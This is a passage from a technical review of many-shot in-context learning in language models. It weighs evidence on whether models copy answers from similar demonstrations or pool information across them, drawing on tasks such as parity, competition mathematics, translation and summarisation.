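Both models reach 50% at 59 demonstrations. The pooling curve is S-shaped, while the copying curve rises fastest at the start. Bigelow and colleagues' curves are S-shaped, which fits pooling better. But the shape is weak evidence for either account, because a copying model could also produce an S-shape if it needed two or three matches to override its prior, and a pooling curve would flatten if the prior varied from query to query.

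Researchers could separate these explanations by holding the closest match constant. For each query, they could remove every demonstration above a certain similarity, keep one just below it, and add less similar ones to make prompts of 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, with the labels balanced throughout. If the model copies its closest match, it should follow the flipped labels about equally often at all three lengths, but if it pools evidence, it should follow them more often in the longer prompts. The class account is harder to test this way, because a fixed amount of attention could also produce a nearly flat curve.

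Another test would keep the prompt the same and compare queries at different distances from their nearest demonstration. If the model copies labels from similar demonstrations, it should return to the usual labels for distant queries. It should still flip the labels of distant queries if it has learned the flip as a rule, or if it looks up examples by class and recognises the query's class. Distant queries may be harder, so each one should also be tested with the usual labels for comparison.

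### Functions that copying can't solve

Even when a task is new to a model, the model can sometimes do it by copying answers from similar examples in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues asked models which of two co-authors of their paper had written a private message, which no model could have learned in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing. The successful models might have combined evidence about each author's style, or found a message on a similar subject in the prompt and copied the name.

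Copying is much less useful when the output has to be built from the query. Wei and colleagues tested their models with four demonstrations on list functions, such as removing the last number from a list, where copying another example's output would nearly always fail. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 in the largest, even though the tuning had used only text classification. But the models may already have had the skill, as with naming capitals.

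Parity is harder because similar inputs often have different outputs. In a task called Parity-20, the model reads 20 binary digits and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Bornschein and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro got the whole sequence right about 20% of the time with 100 demonstrations. Gemma-2 27B reached about 2% at best, even with 300 demonstrations, although fine-tuning on about 100 examples brought it to 100%.

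Gemini can't have copied whole answers, because the closest of 100 random strings typically differs from the query in four or five digits, and the first difference makes the copied answer wrong. But it could have copied individual steps. Each step depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, which gives four possible cases. About 97% of demonstrations contain all four, so a model could look up every step in a single demonstration.

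A version with only one answer per string would prevent this. Suppose the prompt contains every string of eight binary digits except the query, with one invented label for strings that have an even number of ones and another for those that have an odd number. The eight strings closest to the query differ from it by one digit, so they all have the opposite label. A model that copied the label of any of them would always be wrong. An equal vote among all 255 demonstrations would also be wrong, by 128 to 127. A model that had learned the rule would be right, and one that couldn't represent parity would probably score around 50%. An accuracy far below 50% would therefore be direct evidence of copying from similar examples.

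## Reasoning and generation tasks, where a similar example may not help

On most mathematics problems, translations and summaries, a model can't succeed by copying another demonstration's output, because each query requires a different one. If models use long prompts by retrieving similar examples, extra demonstrations should therefore help little unless the model can copy a method. If models pool information across all the examples, extra demonstrations should help whenever the examples share something the model can learn.

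### Tasks where removing similar examples changes little

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou and colleagues found eleven tasks with a sample learning ratio near 1, meaning that removing the most similar demonstrations did about as much harm as removing the least similar ones. Five are sets of mathematics problems, two are sets of science questions, and the other four are news summarisation, sorting words, closing brackets and spotting errors in translations.

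A ratio near 1 is weak evidence of pooling, since the model may be ignoring its demonstrations. The ratio also depends on using word overlap to measure similarity. Two problems with the same solution may share few words, so the tenth of the demonstrations that Zou and colleagues removed as "most similar" may not have included the most useful ones.

Their check, which compares adding new demonstrations with repeating old ones, starts from a prompt of 1,000 tokens and averages over six longer ones, from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens:

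global context index = (1/6) Σ (1 − score with repeats / score with new demonstrations)

Llama-3.1-70B had an index near zero on word sorting and school science questions, and a positive index on mathematics, summarisation, closing brackets and spotting translation errors. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its index was near zero when the demonstrations gave only the answers and positive when they included explanations. This difference suggests that the model could learn something from the explanations that it couldn't learn from the answers.

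But a positive index can also mean that repetition does harm. If new demonstrations raise a score from 45 to 50 and repeats leave it at 45, that prompt length contributes 0.10 to the index. It also contributes 0.10 if new demonstrations leave the score at 45 and repeats lower it to 40.5. Repetition could plausibly do harm here, because a 1,000-token prompt has room for only two to five competition problems, or one news article. At 64,000 tokens, the repeated summarisation prompt would contain about a hundred copies of the same article.

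### What longer prompts add

The scores themselves show how much the new demonstrations helped. The table compares the five "similar-sample" tasks, which are mostly classification, with the nine "all-sample" tasks that remained after Zou and colleagues dropped word sorting and the school science questions:

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
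| Llama-3.1-70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | All-sample | 45.5 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | All-sample | 47.4 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All-sample | 58.3 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
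| Mistral-Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral-Large | All-sample | 57.1 | 56.1 | 53.3 | 43.0 | 13.1 |

On the similar-sample tasks, scores rise by about 30 to 40 points and peak at 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. On the all-sample tasks, the largest gain is about 7 points, and Mistral-Large's scores only fall. The gains differ partly because of how much the model still has to learn at 1,000 tokens. A Banking-77 prompt of that length shows only about 42% of the labels, whereas the model has already learned most of what a mathematics problem requires.

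Llama-3.1-70B's working shows how its performance collapsed with 128,000 tokens of demonstrations. When asked how many ways there are to choose two pizza toppings from nine, it correctly answered 36 with 16,000 tokens of demonstrations. With 128,000, it calculated the number of pairs as 42, doubled it, and answered 84. On other problems, it kept repeating the same line of working.

### Worked solutions in the prompt

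Chung and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and DetectiveQA (questions about detective novels). They gave the models up to 128 demonstrations, each with a question, a written solution and a final answer. A geometry demonstration can be thirty times as long as one from Banking-77, so far fewer fit in a prompt.

One study compared four ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) with four reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). With more demonstrations, the ordinary models' performance on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models mostly improved on mathematics. For example, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128.

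The improvement was not steady, however. These are the scores with the demonstrations in their original order, including those of GPT-5.2, which Chung and colleagues added for a later experiment:

| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
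| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

All of Qwen3-14B's gain on geometry came between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and the model did worse on DetectiveQA with 128 than with 16. GPT-5.2 improved on DetectiveQA but not on geometry. Reasoning models therefore don't always benefit from more demonstrations.

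Chung and colleagues argue that models need to reason at length to make use of the demonstrations. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its geometry score with 128 demonstrations fell to 65.8%. But reasoning at length helps with geometry even without demonstrations. To establish that it helps the model use them, they would have to show that increasing the demonstrations from 16 to 128 improves the score less when reasoning is switched off.

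### Similar questions with different solutions

Chung and colleagues also compared the most and least similar demonstrations on reasoning tasks, using an embedding model to rank the training questions by similarity. The most similar demonstrations had given better results on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they gave worse results, averaged over five models, than either the least similar questions or an unselected set.

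In their example, the query describes a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80 and a perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side. It asks for the length of one of the two parts into which the perpendicular divides that side. The retrieved question also asks for a length in a diagram of right-angled triangles, but those triangles have 60° angles, so its solution just halves a length twice. The query has no 60° angles, so a model that imitated this solution would get the query wrong.

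This is good evidence against the idea that longer prompts help on reasoning tasks because they contain more similar questions. It doesn't show that every similar question misleads the model, since a set of 128 similar questions may cover fewer methods than a random set. Chung and colleagues also put the most similar question first, farthest from the query, which may have reduced its influence.

### Learning a procedure or a format

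Chung and colleagues propose that reasoning models treat the prompt as a course of study, from which they learn procedures as they read. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the written solutions with the solution to the first question. These are the geometry scores:

| Model | Solutions in the prompt | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
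| Qwen3-8B | Each question's own | 57.6 | 67.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | First question's, repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Each question's own | 66.2 | 73.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | First question's, repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 | 3.6 |

They take the lower scores at 128 demonstrations as direct evidence that the models learn procedures, but the differences are 6 and 12 questions out of 479. It is more striking that 87% of the gain remained in the smaller model and about half in the larger. Most of what Qwen3-8B gained from the longer prompt therefore can't have come from matching each problem to its method.

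Alternatively, the demonstrations may mainly show the model how to write the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that this is their main role in recent strong models, which reason no better with worked examples than without them. The format would matter in Chung's tests, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The altered prompts still contained the questions and final answers, so the models could learn the format from them. But it would be surprising if a model needed more than 64 demonstrations to learn how to write an answer.

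Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% on geometry with 16 of the dataset's solutions as demonstrations, and 35.6% with its own solutions that had reached the wrong answer. A model is unlikely to learn a new method from its own failed attempts, so the advantage probably comes from style or format. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own writing more easily. Increasing the number of these solutions to 90 raised the score only to 36.1%, so the additional ones taught the model very little. Wan and colleagues also used solutions that the model had written, but kept only those with correct answers.

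Prompt length itself could also have an effect. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 16 to 128 shortened Qwen3-14B's train of thought on geometry by 24%, while accuracy rose. Chung and colleagues infer that the model had absorbed the procedures and needed less reasoning. It might instead have been imitating the dataset's short solutions. Measuring the train of thought on the prompts with repeated solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

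### Does order matter more in longer prompts?

If the model learns from the demonstrations in sequence, their order should matter. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, the spread of scores across five random orders grew as they added demonstrations, but on classification tasks it stayed small.

When they repeated the test with a new set of demonstrations, the pattern was less clear. The standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry and from 0.8 to 1.4 for Qwen3-8B on number theory, but fell from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B on number theory. Five orders are too few to measure such changes well. Even if the true standard deviation stayed the same, the second estimate would be at least double the first about one time in ten.

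Their explanation is that a good order moves smoothly from one idea to the next. They turn each demonstration into a vector e_i, so that the prompt traces a path, and measure how sharply the path turns at each demonstration:

θ_i = the angle between (e_i − e_(i−1)) and (e_(i+1) − e_i)

Across three kinds of mathematics problem, orders with sharper turns had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. Chung and colleagues then designed a method that looks for an order with short steps and gentle turns. Its largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. They also built an order that kept the short steps but made the turns sharp. Averaging their results by prompt length gives these advantages for the smooth order, in points:

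| Smooth order compared with | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order (six combinations of model and task) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Order with sharp turns (four combinations) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The smooth order did better than the sharp one in all sixteen comparisons, which is good evidence that order matters. But its average advantage shrank as prompts grew, so smoothness doesn't explain why order would matter more in long prompts. Random orders should also differ less in average smoothness as they get longer, because every long one contains many sharp turns.

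The order of demonstrations could matter because the model learns from them in sequence, as a student follows a course, or because it gives extra weight to the last few. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could reverse the smooth order, which changes which demonstrations come last but leaves every turn equally sharp.

### Retrieving by method

A model could still be retrieving examples, but by solution method instead of wording. Embeddings are a poor guide to which problems share a method. In *MathNet*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems to look different but stay mathematically equivalent. For example, a problem about the divisors of a number became a story about a theatre manager arranging seats in rows. They also wrote decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics.

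The embedding model that Chung and colleagues used, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, ranked the equivalent problem first for only 5.9% of queries, averaged over three levels of disguise. The equivalent problem was in the top ten for 72% of queries, but for only 37% at the heaviest level of disguise. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested two other embedding models and found that in at least 95% of failures, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the equivalent problem did.

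Chung's prompts of "similar" questions could therefore have contained many problems that needed a different method. That would explain why they did badly, but it doesn't show whether a model given 128 random problems finds and uses the ones with the right method.

The closest evidence comes from prompts with a single worked example. Wen and colleagues gave seven models 35 competition problems, with either no example, one chosen by an embedding model, or one that experts had chosen for its related solution. In one pair, both problems ask for a proof that two products of consecutive whole numbers can't be equal when one has far more factors than the other. Averaged over the seven models, the scores were:

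| Graders | No example | Chosen by embedding | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Language models | 62.2% | 60.5% | 65.4% |

The experts' examples scored highest on average with both kinds of grader, but with only 35 problems the differences could be due to chance. Whether the examples selected with the embedding model helped or hurt also depends on the grader.

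Rashid and Kellis ran a larger test with 210 problems and one model, DeepSeek-V4-flash. Accuracy was between 67% and 70% whether they gave it no example, a misleading one, or an equivalent problem with its solution. The result is weak evidence about retrieval because the model had almost no room to improve. On the 127 problems where it finished its answer under all three conditions, it was right at least 97% of the time. Most of its failures came from running out of space before it finished answering.

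There are better ways to measure similarity of method. In *SABER-Math*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise the main idea of each solution in at most 30 words, and used the overlap between summaries to find related problems. They also found that embedding models trained for reasoning were best at ranking problems by mathematical relevance. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) has a model name the skill each question needs, and chooses examples that need the same skill. *AdaptMI* (2025) picks one random example for each skill on a list.

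Researchers could use such labels to remove from a long prompt every problem that shares the query's method, and compare this with removing the same number of other problems on the same topic. If models retrieve by method, removing the problems that share it should hurt performance much more. No study up to late 2026 appears to have tried this with a hundred or more worked solutions.

### Translation and summarisation

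*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* compared choosing 64 demonstrations at random with four methods that choose them by similarity, variety or difficulty. Choosing by similarity was significantly better than random selection in 1 of 18 combinations of model and task for translation, none of 9 for summarisation, and 1 of 12 for reasoning. Across all four methods, 5 of 156 comparisons outside classification showed a significant improvement, no more than would be expected by chance.

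The study ran each translation and summarisation test only three times, so it could have missed small effects. But the translation scores suggest that any benefit in translation was very small. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the four methods never beat random selection by more than 0.011 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference translation. Putting the most similar demonstrations first or last also made no clear difference in translation, summarisation or reasoning.

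More examples helped with translation, even though choosing similar ones didn't. Adding 1,500 machine-written examples raised Gemini's score for translating English into Northern Kurdish from 0.439 to 0.469, while the best selection method reached only 0.443. This result is consistent with pooling, but also with retrieval of individual words. A new sentence may have no close match in the prompt, yet each of its words may appear in a different demonstration. The model could then look up each word separately, and the full translation would draw on many examples.

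In summarisation, a model has less to learn from the demonstrations, because the content of a summary comes from the article. The demonstrations can show how long a summary should be and what to leave out. In Zou and colleagues' tests, summaries improved as prompts grew, but more and more slowly. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B began to write longer summaries and depart from the one-sentence format, even though every demonstration followed it.
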